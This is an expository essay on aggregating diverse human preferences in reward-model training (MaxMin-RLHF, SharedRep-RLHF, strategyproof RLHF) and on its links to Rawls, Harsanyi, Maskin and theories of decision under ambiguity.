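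Demographic records reveal some differences between groups. In *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2025) used the personal details in PRISM to measure how often nine reward models agreed with different groups. The gap between the religious groups with the highest and lowest agreement ranged from 7.8 to 16.1 percentage points across the models. Gaps by gender were no larger than 5.6 points. But as Halpern and colleagues point out, people who share every recorded trait can still disagree sharply, so these categories may not match how people divide on a particular prompt.

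Even stable disagreement between identified annotators may not reflect different values. Ghafouri and colleagues describe some annotators who read "helpful" as informative and others who read it as emotionally supportive or actionable. Each annotator can answer consistently, so repeating the question won't expose the misunderstanding. They recommend fixing the instructions.

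## SharedRep-RLHF, where each group's wishes are themselves uncertain

Even when annotators answer carefully and their groups are known, developers still have to estimate what each group wants. A small group supplies few comparisons, so its reward model is likely to be the least accurate. In *SharedRep-RLHF* (AAAI 2026), Arpan Mukherjee, Marcello Bullo and Deniz Gündüz examined how this affects MaxMin-RLHF. They repeated that paper's film-review experiment, in which the minority wants brevity, and varied the minority's share of the data from 1% to 20%. As the share shrank, the minority's score worsened and fell well below that of a policy trained on the true rewards. The groups came close to parity only when the minority supplied about 20% of the data, the share Chakraborty and colleagues had used.

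Both readings of the minimum apply here. The groups want different things, and the developer is also unsure what each of them wants.

### Shared features, separate weights

Suppose a group's reward is a weighted sum of $d$ features of the prompt and response, where $d$ is often in the hundreds or thousands. If the group supplies $N_u$ comparisons, the error in its estimated weights is roughly proportional to $\sqrt{d/N_u}$. A group with 1% of the data therefore has an error bound about ten times as large as it would with all the data.

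SharedRep-RLHF assumes that the groups' preferences draw on a few common traits, such as a liking for brevity. It writes the weights of group $u$ as

$$\theta_u = B\,w_u,$$

where $B$ is a table with $d$ rows and $K$ columns, one column per trait, and $w_u$ holds the importance of each trait to the group. Everyone's comparisons help to estimate $B$, while $w_u$ belongs to one group. In the film-review experiment $K$ is 2, so once $B$ is known, the minority's own data have to settle two numbers instead of hundreds.

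Mukherjee and colleagues state that every group's error then shrinks with the total number of comparisons, however few the group itself supplies. This is too strong. If a group supplied no comparisons at all, nobody could estimate $w_u$, no matter how much data the others provided. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, by Huiying Zhong and colleagues, uses a similar decomposition and gives a more plausible bound. With $M$ groups, $n$ comparisons from each and $r$ shared features, each group's error is at most of order

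$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(r^2 + \frac{d\,r^2 \log d}{M} + \log\frac{M}{\delta}\right)}$$

with probability $1-\delta$. The middle term is the cost of learning the shared features, and it falls as more groups join. The first term stays, because each group's own data have to determine its weights. If the groups differ in size, $n$ is the number of comparisons from the smallest.

Zhong and colleagues tested the idea in a simulation with 24 groups, 24 features and three shared dimensions. Learning the shared features jointly produced better policies than learning each group's reward separately at every sample size from 150 to 3,000 comparisons. Pooling all groups into one reward left a large shortfall, even when every group had the same total weight.

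### Three experiments

Mukherjee and colleagues compared their method with MaxMin-RLHF on three tasks, using small language models and simulated preferences. In each task the two groups share one aim:

- For film reviews, the majority wants brevity. The minority's score is 70% positive sentiment and 30% brevity.
- For school mathematics problems, both groups give correctness a weight of 20%. The majority gives the other 80% to brevity, and the minority gives it to a Socratic style that works through guiding questions.
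- For dialogue, the majority's score is 70% harmlessness and 30% helpfulness. The minority cares only about helpfulness.

The table shows average scores under the formulas that generated the preferences, so they measure what each group really got.

| Task and minority share | Minority, MaxMin-RLHF | Minority, SharedRep-RLHF | Majority, MaxMin-RLHF | Majority, SharedRep-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
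| Film reviews, 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.445 | 0.693 |
| Film reviews, 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.523 | 0.750 |
| Mathematics, 1% | 0.239 | 0.310 | 0.405 | 0.598 |
| Mathematics, 20% | 0.296 | 0.270 | 0.522 | 0.599 |
| Dialogue, 1% | −0.038 | 0.017 | −0.119 | −0.329 |

On film reviews, SharedRep-RLHF helped the minority at every share tested. But the worst-off group under MaxMin-RLHF was the majority. When the minority's share was 1%, the lowest group score rose from 0.445 under MaxMin-RLHF to 0.687 under SharedRep-RLHF. The majority had supplied 99% of the data, so a shortage of its own comparisons can't explain its low score. The inaccurate minority model may have wrongly scored the minority as worst off and so steered training for both groups.

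The mathematics results are less consistent. With a minority share of 5%, SharedRep-RLHF raised the minority's score to 0.288, from 0.137 under MaxMin-RLHF. With shares of 15% and 20%, MaxMin-RLHF scored slightly higher for the minority. Its minority score was also higher at 1% than at 5%, although more minority data should not lower the score. Chance differences between training runs may therefore be larger than the reported margins of 0.004 or less suggest.

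In the dialogue task the majority was again the worst-off group, and SharedRep-RLHF lowered its score from −0.119 to −0.329. By the max-min objective this is a worse result, even though the minority gained. With a minority share of 10%, the majority's score fell from −0.221 to −0.244. Mukherjee and colleagues emphasize the minority's gains and the win rates, which changed by no more than two percentage points, but the max-min objective depends on the worst-off group, which need not be the smallest.

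### A minimum inside a minimum

A developer who wants to protect the worst-off group and also allow for errors about each group can use two minimums. Let $\mathcal{U}_g$ be the uncertainty set for group $g$, meaning the reward functions that its data still allow. The nested objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{g}\; \min_{r \in \mathcal{U}_g} J_r(\pi).$$

The inner minimum scores each group pessimistically, and the outer minimum selects the group with the lowest score. A single minimum over all the reward functions in all the sets would produce the same policy, but it would hide which functions are competing guesses about the same group's wishes. If two groups have five candidate rewards each, new data may rule out four of one group's five, but no data could justify removing all five, because the group would still exist.

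*SharedRep-RLHF* uses both minimums but mostly in different places. Its statement of the MaxMin-RLHF objective takes a minimum over groups, with a single estimated reward for each. Its theorem comparing the two methods' estimates takes a minimum over the rewards that the data allow for one group, and concerns policies trained for that group alone. Only the final algorithm combines pessimism with a choice among groups:

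$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{u}\;\Big\{\mathbb{E}\big[\hat r_u(x,y)\big] - \eta\,\Gamma(\pi) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big\}.$$

Here $\hat r_u$ is the estimated reward of group $u$, and $\eta\,\Gamma(\pi)$ is a penalty that grows when the data provide little information about the policy's usual responses. The penalty has no subscript $u$, so it lowers every group's score by the same amount. It can steer training away from unfamiliar responses, but it cannot change which group counts as worst off under a given policy. The published training settings include a drift penalty but no uncertainty penalty, so the experiments appear to test only the outer minimum.

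Zhong and colleagues write out the full nested objective, with a separate uncertainty set for each group. Their error bound includes $\log(M/\delta)$ so that all $M$ sets contain the truth at once. Without this adjustment, that becomes less likely as groups are added. If each of ten sets independently had a 95% chance of containing the truth, all ten would do so only about 60% of the time.

### Priority for the group about which least is known

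Suppose that under the current policy, group A's estimated welfare is 5 ± 0.5 and group B's is 6 ± 3. The nested rule compares the lower ends of these ranges, 4.5 and 3, and prioritizes B, even though A's best estimate is lower. If the ranges are 95% intervals and the errors are independent and normally distributed, the probability that A is worse off is about 74%.

This matters in practice if the developer can add one point to either group's welfare without changing the uncertainty. Helping B raises the lowest pessimistic score from 3 to 4, while helping A leaves it at 3. A developer who applied the egalitarian rule to the best estimates would help A instead, raising the lowest estimate from 5 to 6.

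One reason to favour B is that it could be harmed more. Its welfare could plausibly be as low as 3, but A's is unlikely to be much below 4.5. Even a moderately cautious developer who doesn't use a strict minimum would put B first, because the softened minimum of Hahami and colleagues with $\tau = 1$ gives A a score of 4.97 and B 4.83.

The estimate for B is also more likely to be too high, since training most easily finds overrated responses where a reward model is least accurate. A rule based on best estimates would then treat B as well served because B's reward model is poor. B's members may have had no say in how much data the developer collected from them, yet relying on the best estimate leaves them with the risk of that decision.

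A's members can object that they are probably the ones doing worst. They would lose help because the developer knows a lot about them. The priority also depends on the confidence level, a statistical convention that the egalitarian rule does not specify. With 50% intervals instead of 95% ones, the lower ends are 4.83 for A and 4.97 for B, so A gets priority. Priority switches to B above a confidence level of about 57%.

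Priority under the nested rule also doesn't always benefit the group that receives it. Another policy might leave A at 5 ± 0.5 and give B 4 ± 0.5. Its lowest pessimistic score is 3.5, which beats 3, so the nested rule selects it. This reduces the developer's uncertainty about B, but B's expected welfare falls by two points and A gains nothing. On the epistemic reading, this loss is a normal result of caution, and one can defend it as insurance for B, but it is hard to defend as a way of helping the disadvantaged.

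Both sides have reason to want more data from B. If the interval narrows with the square root of the number of comparisons, four times as many comparisons would halve B's margin to 1.5 and make the lower ends of the two groups' intervals equal. If B's estimate stayed at 6, any data beyond that would give A priority. Giving B priority until the data arrive is easier to justify than giving it priority permanently, especially if the developer is responsible for the shortage of data.

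Identifying the worst-off group can take a lot of data, however. Mukherjee and colleagues prove that a number of comparisons growing roughly as $1/\Delta^4$ is enough, where $\Delta$ is the gap between the worst-off group and the next, so halving the gap multiplies this number by about 16. They measure the gap in entropy, which is how evenly a group's own best policy would spread probability over responses. They take the group with the highest entropy to be the worst off, but this can pick the wrong group. If the reference model gives two responses probability 1/2 each, a group that scores them 10 and 7.1 has higher entropy than one that scores them 1 and −2, although the second group is worse off under every policy.

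The preference for B comes from combining pessimism with priority for the worst-off group. The other two welfare functions in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* reduce that preference. Under the utilitarian average, an extra point counts the same for A as for B, however uncertain either estimate is. Nash welfare with two groups is the square root of the product of their scores. With the best estimates, giving the extra point to A produces a slightly higher result than giving it to B, 6.00 against 5.92. With the pessimistic scores, giving it to B produces the higher result, 4.24 against 4.06. The developer can therefore keep the pessimism but choose a less egalitarian welfare function to limit how much uncertainty affects which group gets priority.

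### Annotators who misreport

So far, the uncertainty about each group has come from having too few honest answers. If training maximizes the lowest score, annotators also have a reason to make their own scores look low. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) prove in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that MaxMin-RLHF is open to this kind of manipulation. A method is strategyproof if no annotator can get a better outcome by misreporting, whatever the others do.

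Their example has two annotators and unlimited data. Response $y$ is worth 0.5 to each annotator, while $y'$ is worth 0.75 to the first and 0.375 to the second. If both answer honestly, the max-min choice is $y$. If the first annotator instead answers as if $y$ were worth nothing to them, they choose $y'$ over $y$ about 68% of the time instead of 56%. The lowest reported score for $y$ drops to 0, so a policy that must pick one response switches to $y'$. The first annotator gains 0.25 and the second loses 0.125. If the policy can mix responses, it gives $y'$ a probability of 4/7 and the first annotator still gains.

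Averaging is no safer. Kleine Buening and colleagues also study the pessimistic average from *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, whose guarantees assume honest feedback. In their worst case, one annotator makes a tiny personal gain by pretending to care strongly about a feature that nobody values, and average welfare falls from nearly its maximum to nearly zero.

No method can fully remove the incentive to misreport without sacrificing welfare in some cases. In voting theory, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem says that when a voting rule can produce three or more outcomes, only a dictatorship gives voters no reason to misreport. Kleine Buening and colleagues use it to prove that, in the worst case, any strategyproof training method with $k$ annotators achieves at most $1/k$ of the best possible average welfare, or 10% with ten annotators.

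They propose a compromise that estimates how much each annotator values each feature, takes the median for each feature, and scores policies pessimistically. Exaggeration has little effect on a median. If three annotators give a feature values of 1, 2 and 6, the median is 2, and it stays at 2 if the third reports 60, while the mean rises from 3 to 21. When policies can vary each feature independently, the most an annotator can gain by misreporting shrinks as the data grow. But the median does not protect the worst-off group, and in the earlier example of a hundred people it would reflect the wishes of the ninety.

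Under the nested rule, a group could also gain priority by answering fewer questions, though their model excludes this by fixing the number of comparisons per annotator. If group A supplied only a sixteenth of its comparisons, its margin would grow from 0.5 to 2 and its pessimistic score would fall to 3, equal to B's.

Nothing comparable happens among hypotheses about one person. In a reward ensemble, a model that gives response A a score of 1 has no interest in whether the policy avoids A, and its score stays the same when the developer switches from the mean to the minimum. Annotators can change their answers in response to such a switch, since they have interests in the outcome and may know how the developer will use those answers. A developer who aggregates groups must therefore consider how the rule will affect the data, as well as which policy it selects for given data.

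Someone could still corrupt the data behind an ensemble, for instance by giving false answers about what another person wants, but that would again be a conflict between people. A single user might also exaggerate their own preferences to overcome a developer's caution, but they would want the outcome the developer is trying to provide. The results of Kleine Buening and colleagues fit this distinction. When $k = 1$, their limit of $1/k$ allows the best possible welfare, and the error bound for their median method reduces to the standard one for learning a single person's reward from fixed data.

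## Rawls's original position, where a rule for ignorance becomes a rule of justice

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls made the best-known argument for favouring the worst-off. He asks people to treat one another's lives as hypotheses about their own. His argument starts from a rule for choosing under uncertainty, as the epistemic reading does, and ends with a rule for dividing benefits among people, as the distributive reading does. If it succeeds, the same reason can support both caution under uncertainty and equality among people.

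### From Wald's rule to the difference principle

The maximin rule for choosing under uncertainty comes from the statistician Abraham Wald, who published on it in 1939 and 1945. It suits someone who doesn't know how likely the possible states of the world are, and it applies max-min to those states instead of to reward models. Suppose a farmer can plant a crop worth 10 in a wet year and 0 in a dry one, or a crop worth 3 in either. Under Wald's rule, the farmer plants the second crop because its worst outcome is 3, while the first crop's is 0.

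Rawls imagines people choosing principles for their society from an "original position." A "veil of ignorance" hides each person's social position, talents and attitudes, so nobody can design the rules to suit themselves. Rawls adds that they have no basis for judging how likely they are to occupy any given position. The positions in a society correspond to the farmer's wet and dry years, and the worst state is the position of the worst-off member. People who follow Wald's rule will choose the society in which that position is best. This leads to Rawls's difference principle, which allows social and economic inequalities only if they are to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged.

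Mongin and Pivato (2021), in *Rawls's difference principle and maximin rule of allocation*, point out that Rawls also defends the principle directly, without using the original position. He argues that the distribution of talents is a collective asset, so those born with more should benefit only in ways that also help those born with less. This argument doesn't depend on anyone being ignorant. Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, calls the maximin criterion of equity and the maximin rule for uncertainty "two very different things" and promises reasons for the first that don't depend on the second. An objection to using Wald's rule behind the veil therefore doesn't affect the direct argument.

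The difference principle is also narrower than a max-min objective over reward models. It ranks below equal liberty and equal opportunity, and it distributes "primary goods," things like income that are useful whatever a person wants. A group reward model scores how much a group likes a response, which is closer to the utilities in the egalitarian rule that Chakraborty and colleagues took from Sen.

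### Harsanyi's equal chances

The economist John Harsanyi had described a similar observer in 1953 and reached a different conclusion. Harsanyi's observer treats ignorance of their identity as an equal chance of being anyone, and maximizes expected utility. If the $n$ members of a society have utilities $u_1, \dots, u_n$, the observer ranks societies by

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}u_i,$$

which is average utility. Nebel, in *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance*, illustrates this with two people. In one distribution Ann and Bob both have a welfare of 2, and in the other Ann has 4 and Bob has 0. Harsanyi's observer expects 2 either way and is indifferent. Wald's rule favours the equal distribution.

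For the hundred people who score responses A, B and C, the observer faces the same gamble as the developer with 90% credence in model 1, and the gamble again favours A. Because the veil turns a choice for a hundred people into a choice for one, anyone who uses it to defend B must answer the objection that choosing B is too cautious. They can no longer reply that the high scores of the ninety do nothing for the ten, because behind the veil the same chooser could receive any of the gains or losses.

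Rawls's main reply to Harsanyi is that the equal chances have no basis. Gajdos and Kandil (2007), in *The ignorant observer*, note that Rawls and Harsanyi agree about using probabilities that have an objective basis, but disagree about what to do without them. Harsanyi treats knowing nothing about one's identity as knowing that all identities are equally likely, which amounts to being neutral towards uncertainty, while Rawls assumes an extreme aversion to it. Gajdos and Kandil argue that both are psychological attitudes and that rationality requires neither.

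They then build a model that leaves the attitude open. Their observer considers every probability distribution over identities possible, and under their most restrictive conditions ranks a social alternative $y$ by

$$V(y) = \theta \min_i V_i(y) + (1-\theta)\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} V_i(y),$$

where $V_i$ is person $i$'s utility on a common scale and $\theta$ lies between 0 and 1. Harsanyi's rule is the case $\theta = 0$ and Rawls's is $\theta = 1$. The formula has the same form as the blend that Ramesh and colleagues use to soften their worst-case loss. Gajdos and Kandil conclude that impartiality cannot decide between Rawls and Harsanyi. If $\theta$ measures only how much the observer dislikes uncertainty, it is also unclear why it should determine how much priority the worst-off deserve.

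Harsanyi also objected in 1975 that maximin gives the wrong answers in everyday cases, such as doctors allocating medical resources or universities awarding scholarships to people with different long-term prospects. Rawls replied that the difference principle applies to the basic structure of society, not to such "small-scale situations". Mongin and Pivato find this reply hasty, because a small example can represent a choice between types of society, such as laissez-faire and social insurance. Rawls's reply would also limit the principle's use in machine learning, because choosing how a chatbot answers a prompt looks more like awarding a scholarship than designing a constitution.

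Rawls also warns, in a line Nebel quotes, against adopting for society "the principle of rational choice for one man," because a gain to one person does not make up for a loss to another. This is a strong objection to deriving utilitarianism from individual prudence, but it also applies to deriving maximin that way. The objection fits Rawls's direct defence better than the original position.

### States translated into people

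Maskin (1979), in *Decision-Making Under Ignorance with Implications for Social Choice*, makes the step from ignorance to justice precise. A decision assigns an outcome to every state of nature. Maskin replaces state $i$ with person $i$, each decision with a social alternative, and the decision maker's utility for the outcome in state $i$ with person $i$'s utility. Each condition on a good rule for ignorance then has a counterpart for social choice.

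| Choosing under ignorance | Choosing for society |
|---|---|
| Symmetry: relabelling the states changes nothing | Anonymity: exchanging people's places changes nothing |
| Admissibility: reject an option if another is better in some state and worse in none | Strong Pareto: rank an alternative lower if another is better for someone and worse for nobody |
| Non-discriminating states: ignore a state in which all options have the same outcome | Indifferent individuals: ignore a person who fares the same under all alternatives |
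| Ordinality: only the order of outcomes matters, across states | Coordinality: only the order of welfare levels matters, across people |

If a rule meets the conditions in one column, ranks all options consistently, and has enough distinct levels of outcome to work with, it must be either lexicographic maximin (leximin) or its optimistic mirror image. Leximin compares options by their worst outcomes, then by their second-worst if those tie, and so on. A further condition, weak pessimism, excludes the mirror image by requiring only that the option with the highest best outcome sometimes loses.

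Maskin proves this result about ignorance by translating it into social choice, applying a theorem by Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers, and translating back. He uses a theorem about society to support a rule for individual decisions, the reverse of Rawls's argument. The formal correspondence therefore does not show that either subject is the foundation of the other.

The conditions also need different defences in the two columns. Symmetry is plausible while the decision maker has no evidence about the states, but a forecast that a wet year is much more likely would be a good reason to treat the states differently. Anonymity doesn't depend on ignorance, because an official who knows everyone's name and circumstances can still hold that a given level of welfare matters equally whoever has it.

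The plain max-min objective violates the third condition in both columns. Suppose a third group scores A, B and C at 0. Every response then has a lowest score of 0, so max-min ranks all three equally, even though the choice matters a great deal to the other two groups. Leximin breaks the tie in favor of B. If the third reward model were instead a faulty hypothesis about one user, a developer could delete it.

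### Copies of a state and copies of a person

The plain maximin rule does satisfy another condition on Maskin's list, deletion of repetitious states. If each option has the same outcome in one state as in another, merging the two states must not change the choice. Maskin thinks this condition captures the idea of complete ignorance better than any other.

The case for it is that people can list the same possibilities in many ways. With equal chances of a wet and a dry year, the farmer's first crop has an average value of 5 and beats the second. If the farmer instead divides dry years into those with a cold, a mild and a hot spring, and gives the four states equal chances, the first crop's average falls to 2.5 and the second crop wins, even though the farmer has learned nothing new. Wald's rule selects the second crop under both descriptions. A reward ensemble raises the same issue. If three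 of five members have learned the same mistake, the mean counts it three times, but the minimum is the same as if only one had learned it.

Maskin does not apply this condition to social choice. Applied to people, it would mean that two people who fare alike under every alternative count as one, so the number of people in each position would not matter. Suppose one policy gives Ann 10 and Bob 0, and another gives both of them 3. The maximin rule prefers the second policy, and would still do so if a million more people got the same as Ann under each policy. The condition is attractive when the list of possibilities is arbitrary, since dividing dry years into three kinds only changes the description. It becomes a controversial moral claim when applied to people, because adding a million people changes who gains and loses.

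Under leximin, the number of people who share a position can matter, but only when the worst positions tie. Suppose one policy gives Ann 0 and Bob 2, and another gives Ann 1 and Bob 0. The lowest scores tie, so leximin compares the next-lowest and selects the first policy. If we add a third person who gets the same score as Ann under each policy, leximin selects the second. Adding a duplicate changes the choice, so leximin violates deletion of repetitious states.

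The list of annotator groups is partly arbitrary. A clustering algorithm may split people with nearly identical preferences into two groups, and an equal average over groups would then give their views twice the weight. Taking the minimum over groups avoids this, but so does averaging over people, which still counts everyone. Arbitrary group boundaries are therefore a poor reason to ignore how many people are in each group.

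### Many beliefs and one utility function

Wald's rule uses no probabilities, and Harsanyi's uses exactly one distribution. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a rule in 1989 that covers both and everything between them. It is called max-min expected utility, and it ranks an option $f$ by

$$V(f) = \min_{p \in C}\; \sum_s p(s)\,u(f(s)).$$

Here $f(s)$ is the outcome in state $s$, $u$ is the decision maker's utility function, and $C$ is a set of probability distributions over the states. The rule is ordinary expected utility if $C$ contains a single distribution, and Wald's rule if $C$ contains all of them. A farmer who puts the chance of a wet year between 40% and 60% values the first crop at 4 and plants it. A farmer who allows anything from 20% to 60% values the first crop at 2 and plants the second crop instead.

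The minimum comes from a hedging axiom, which requires a mixture of two equally good options to be at least as good as either. Suppose one bet pays 10 in a wet year and another pays 10 in a dry year, and the farmer is indifferent between them. Half of each pays 5 for certain, which appeals to anyone who dislikes uncertainty. Mongin and Pivato show that the same axiom can express an aversion to inequality. If giving 10 to Ann and nothing to Bob is as good as the reverse, then giving 5 to each is at least as good, and it leaves neither with nothing.

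Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule varies the beliefs and keeps the utility function fixed. The max-min objective over reward models instead varies the function that scores prompts and responses, while their distribution stays fixed for a given policy. One could treat "reward model $k$ is correct" as a state, but the same response would then have a different utility in each state. Gilboa and Schmeidler's theory excludes this because it assumes that an outcome worth 5 in a wet year is worth 5 in a dry one. Their axioms therefore don't justify taking a minimum over reward models without a further assumption that makes the scores comparable.

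Gajdos and Kandil meet the same difficulty when they treat people as states, because a single utility function would require everyone to have the same preferences. They instead give each person a separate function and require all the functions to cover the same range, so that the best and worst attainable lives are equally good or bad for everyone. They acknowledge that this requirement has "a strong ethical meaning." A disabled person might be unable to reach the level that others can. They respond by counting alternatives in which the person is not disabled among the possibilities, so whether the requirement is met depends heavily on which possibilities are counted.

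### An adversary who assigns places

*Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust Objectives in Fair Machine Learning* (Cousins, 2023) restates the original position as a game. A player called the Dæmon creates a world, and an opponent called the Angel then decides which inhabitant the Dæmon will become. If the Angel can choose freely, it always picks the worst-off inhabitant, so the Dæmon's best strategy is to create a world where the worst-off inhabitant is as well off as possible.

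Cousins then restricts the Angel. Let $s_i$ be the welfare of group $i$ and let $W$ be the set of weights from which the Angel may choose. The Dæmon solves

$$\max_s\; \min_{w \in W}\; \sum_i w_i s_i.$$

Different restrictions lead to different welfare functions. In the example of the hundred people, whose true weights are 0.9 and 0.1, they give the following values:

| What the Angel may choose | Resulting welfare function | A | B | C |
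|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any weights | Egalitarian minimum | 1.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Only the true weights | Utilitarian average | 8.2 | 4.0 | 5.7 |
| Weights that leave each group at least 40% of its true weight | 40% average, 60% minimum | 3.9 | 4.0 | 4.1 |
| The numbers 0.9 and 0.1, assigned to either group | Gini | 1.8 | 4.0 | 3.3 |

The Gini function, named after a measure of inequality, gives larger weights to people who are worse off. In the game, it arises when the Dæmon knows the sizes of the groups but not which group has which size. All four functions can be written as a utilitarian average under different assumptions about what the Dæmon knows.

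Cousins rejects the view that egalitarianism is only utilitarianism with more caution, stating that robustness and fairness are deeply related but not the same. The Gini functions also follow from fairness axioms that involve no uncertainty. So does the egalitarian minimum, if one adds the axiom that transferring welfare to someone worse off is always an improvement, however much is lost in the transfer. An egalitarian can accept that axiom while knowing exactly who everyone is. Cousins ends the paper by observing that we help the needy because it seems right, not because we are deluded into thinking we might one day become them.

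The max-min rule can thus be derived in at least two ways. One derivation assumes that the weights are unknown, so a reliable census would undermine it, just as it would when the mix of users is unknown. The other relies on the transfer axiom, so a census would not undermine it.

### Partial knowledge behind the veil

Lara Buchak uses the veil to defend a position between Harsanyi's and Rawls's. Her observer has an equal chance of being anyone but is averse to risk, and so gives worse outcomes more weight than their probabilities alone would. Buchak argues that someone who chooses for others without knowing their attitudes to risk should adopt the most cautious reasonable attitude. The resulting rule gives more weight to people who rank lower in a distribution, as the Gini functions do.

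Nebel illustrates it with weights proportional to 1, 3, 5 and so on, starting from the best-off person, so with two people the worse-off one gets three quarters of the weight. The equal distribution for Ann and Bob is then worth 2, and the unequal one is worth 1.

Under this rule, the size of each group affects the decision. Among the hundred people, the ten who dislike A get 19% of the weight, which is nearly double their share but too little to change the decision. A scores 7.5, C scores 5.4 and B scores 4. C overtakes A when about 37% of people have the minority's preferences, and B overtakes C at about 42%.

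Nebel objects that the rule runs into trouble when the effects of a policy on each person are uncertain. Suppose two states are equally likely and two people, Cat and Dan, would fare as follows:

| Policy | State 1: Cat, Dan | State 2: Cat, Dan |
|---|---|---|
| First | 20, 20 | 50, 10 |
| Second | 20, 15 | 60, 20 |

The second policy offers both people better prospects. Cat gets 20 or 60 instead of 20 or 50, and Dan gets 15 or 20 instead of 10 or 20. But if one applies the weights first to the people in each state and then to the two states, the first policy scores higher, 20 to 19.7. Applying the weights to each person's prospects first avoids this, but Nebel shows that this order sometimes selects a policy whose distribution is worse in every state. A rule taken from one person's attitude to risk is not enough to determine how a society should combine risk with inequality.

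Stefánsson (2019), in *Ambiguity Aversion behind the Veil of Ignorance*, gives the observer less information than Buchak does. The observer has some beliefs about the chances but is unsure what they are, a situation known as ambiguity. For example, someone may think heads is 50% likely both for a fair coin and for a coin that has either two heads or two tails, and still prefer to bet on the fair coin. Stefánsson regards this preference as a form of risk aversion, so Buchak's argument for caution covers it too.

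To represent such preferences, Stefánsson uses a decision theory developed with the philosopher Richard Bradley, in which people can value chances as well as outcomes. Behind the veil, the theory leads to a kind of egalitarianism in which the value of one person's life depends on how others fare. In one example, the lives of a well-off and a badly off group are worth 9 and 4 when considered alone, but 3 and 2 in a society split evenly between the groups. Fixed weights by rank do not work this way. Stefánsson allows that readers may conclude that an argument so sensitive to small modelling choices cannot settle which theory of distribution is right.

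Bradley (2022), in *Impartial Evaluation under Ambiguity*, reaches a conflicting result. It concerns an impartial observer who knows there are several people, and it relies on three weak conditions:

- Exchanging people's levels of welfare within a state makes the outcome no better or worse.
- If one policy's outcome is at least as good as another's in every state, that policy is at least as good overall.
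- If two policies differ only in who gets which level of welfare in each state, and one gives everyone at least as good a prospect and someone a better one, that policy is better. The same holds if both policies give everyone equal welfare in every state.

An example with two urns shows why these conditions rule out ambiguity aversion. The first urn holds five black and five white balls, and the second holds ten balls in an unknown mixture of black and white. Under one policy, a ball is drawn from the first urn, and a benefit goes to Jocelyn if the ball is black and to Kit if it is white. The other policy does the same with the second urn. If ambiguity makes a prospect worse, each person has a better prospect with the first urn, so the third condition favours the first policy. But exactly one of them gets the benefit under either policy, whichever ball is drawn, so the policies are equally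 good according to the other two conditions.

The two people's uncertainties therefore cancel out. Someone behind the veil who thinks only about which person they might be would miss this. Bradley presents the result as a dilemma, since anyone who wants an ambiguity-averse observer must give up one of the conditions.

### Problems that contain both people and states

Because the two problems share a form, any set of conditions that implies maximin for states also implies it for people once translated. Researchers can therefore carry theorems and algorithms from one subject to the other, as Maskin did. But a theorem shows only that whoever accepts the conditions must accept the rule. A reason to accept a condition for states does not automatically support the translated condition for people, as deletion of repetitious states shows.

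The translation also becomes ambiguous when a problem contains people and states at once, as most real ones do. Mongin and Pivato discuss three policies that affect two people and depend on two equally likely states, here the fall of a coin:

| Policy | Heads: Ann, Bob | Tails: Ann, Bob | Lowest entry | Lowest expected welfare | Expected lowest welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann and Bob share the same luck | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
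| The coin decides who benefits | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Ann always benefits | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If people and states were interchangeable, one could take the minimum over all four entries in a row. That minimum is 0 for every policy, so it does not distinguish a fair lottery from permanent favouritism. Taking each person's expected welfare first and then the minimum ranks the favouritism below the first two policies, but ranks those two equally. Taking the minimum in each state first and then the expectation favours the policy that never leaves one person behind, but ranks the lottery no higher than the favouritism.

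Mongin and Pivato recommend a weighted average of these two rules. With equal weights, the policies score 0.5, 0.25 and 0. This ranking depends on knowing which zeros belong to the same person and which to the same state. A zero for Ann is less troubling if the coin could have favoured her, and more troubling if Bob has 1 in the same state.

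## One person at risk compared with two people in conflict

A bad outcome is easier to justify to a person if the same gamble could have gone well for her. Otsuka and Voorhoeve (2009) use this point in *Why it matters that some are worse off than others* to argue against prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more morally the worse off its recipient is in absolute terms. Max-min goes further and gives the worst-off absolute priority, so the argument bears on it too.

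### One patient and a group of patients

A healthy young adult will soon develop one of two impairments, each with 50% probability. The slight impairment would make it difficult to walk more than two kilometres. The very severe one would leave her in bed, except when other people sat her up or moved her about in a wheelchair. She can have only one treatment, and must take it before anyone knows which impairment she will develop. Treatment A would make the very severe impairment merely severe, so that she could sit up by herself all day but would still need help to move about. Treatment B would cure the slight impairment. Neither treatment affects the other impairment.

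In the matching case there is a group of people, half of whom will develop the very severe impairment and half the slight one. A stranger must choose one treatment for all of them. With made-up welfare scores, one table describes both cases:

| Treatment | Very severe impairment | Slight impairment | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 90 | 55 |
| A | 30 | 90 | 60 |
| B | 20 | 100 | 60 |

For the single patient, the two middle columns are possible futures. For the group, they are different people.

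*Prioritarianism and Single-Person Cases* (Algander and Reisner, 2016) describes surveys, cited by Otsuka and Voorhoeve, in which people tended to be indifferent between the treatments for themselves but to prefer A for a group. Otsuka and Voorhoeve think both attitudes are right. In their view, a stranger choosing for the single patient may share her indifference, and may give her B if it would benefit her slightly more, but should choose A for the group.

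No rule that uses only the numbers in the table can give both answers. Utilitarians are indifferent in both cases, while max-min and prioritarianism select A in both. If moral value is the square root of welfare, for example, going from 20 to 30 adds 1.01 and going from 90 to 100 adds 0.51. This rule would still select A if the slight impairment left people at 85 instead of 90, although B would then give the single patient an expected gain of 7.5 points, compared with 5 from A.

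Otsuka and Voorhoeve explain the shift by what they call the unity of the individual. Both futures belong to the patient, so a stranger can weigh them against each other for her sake. A group has no such unity. B does nothing for those who will spend their lives in bed, and its benefits go to people who are already better off. Philosophers call this lack of unity the separateness of persons, and usually raise it against utilitarianism.

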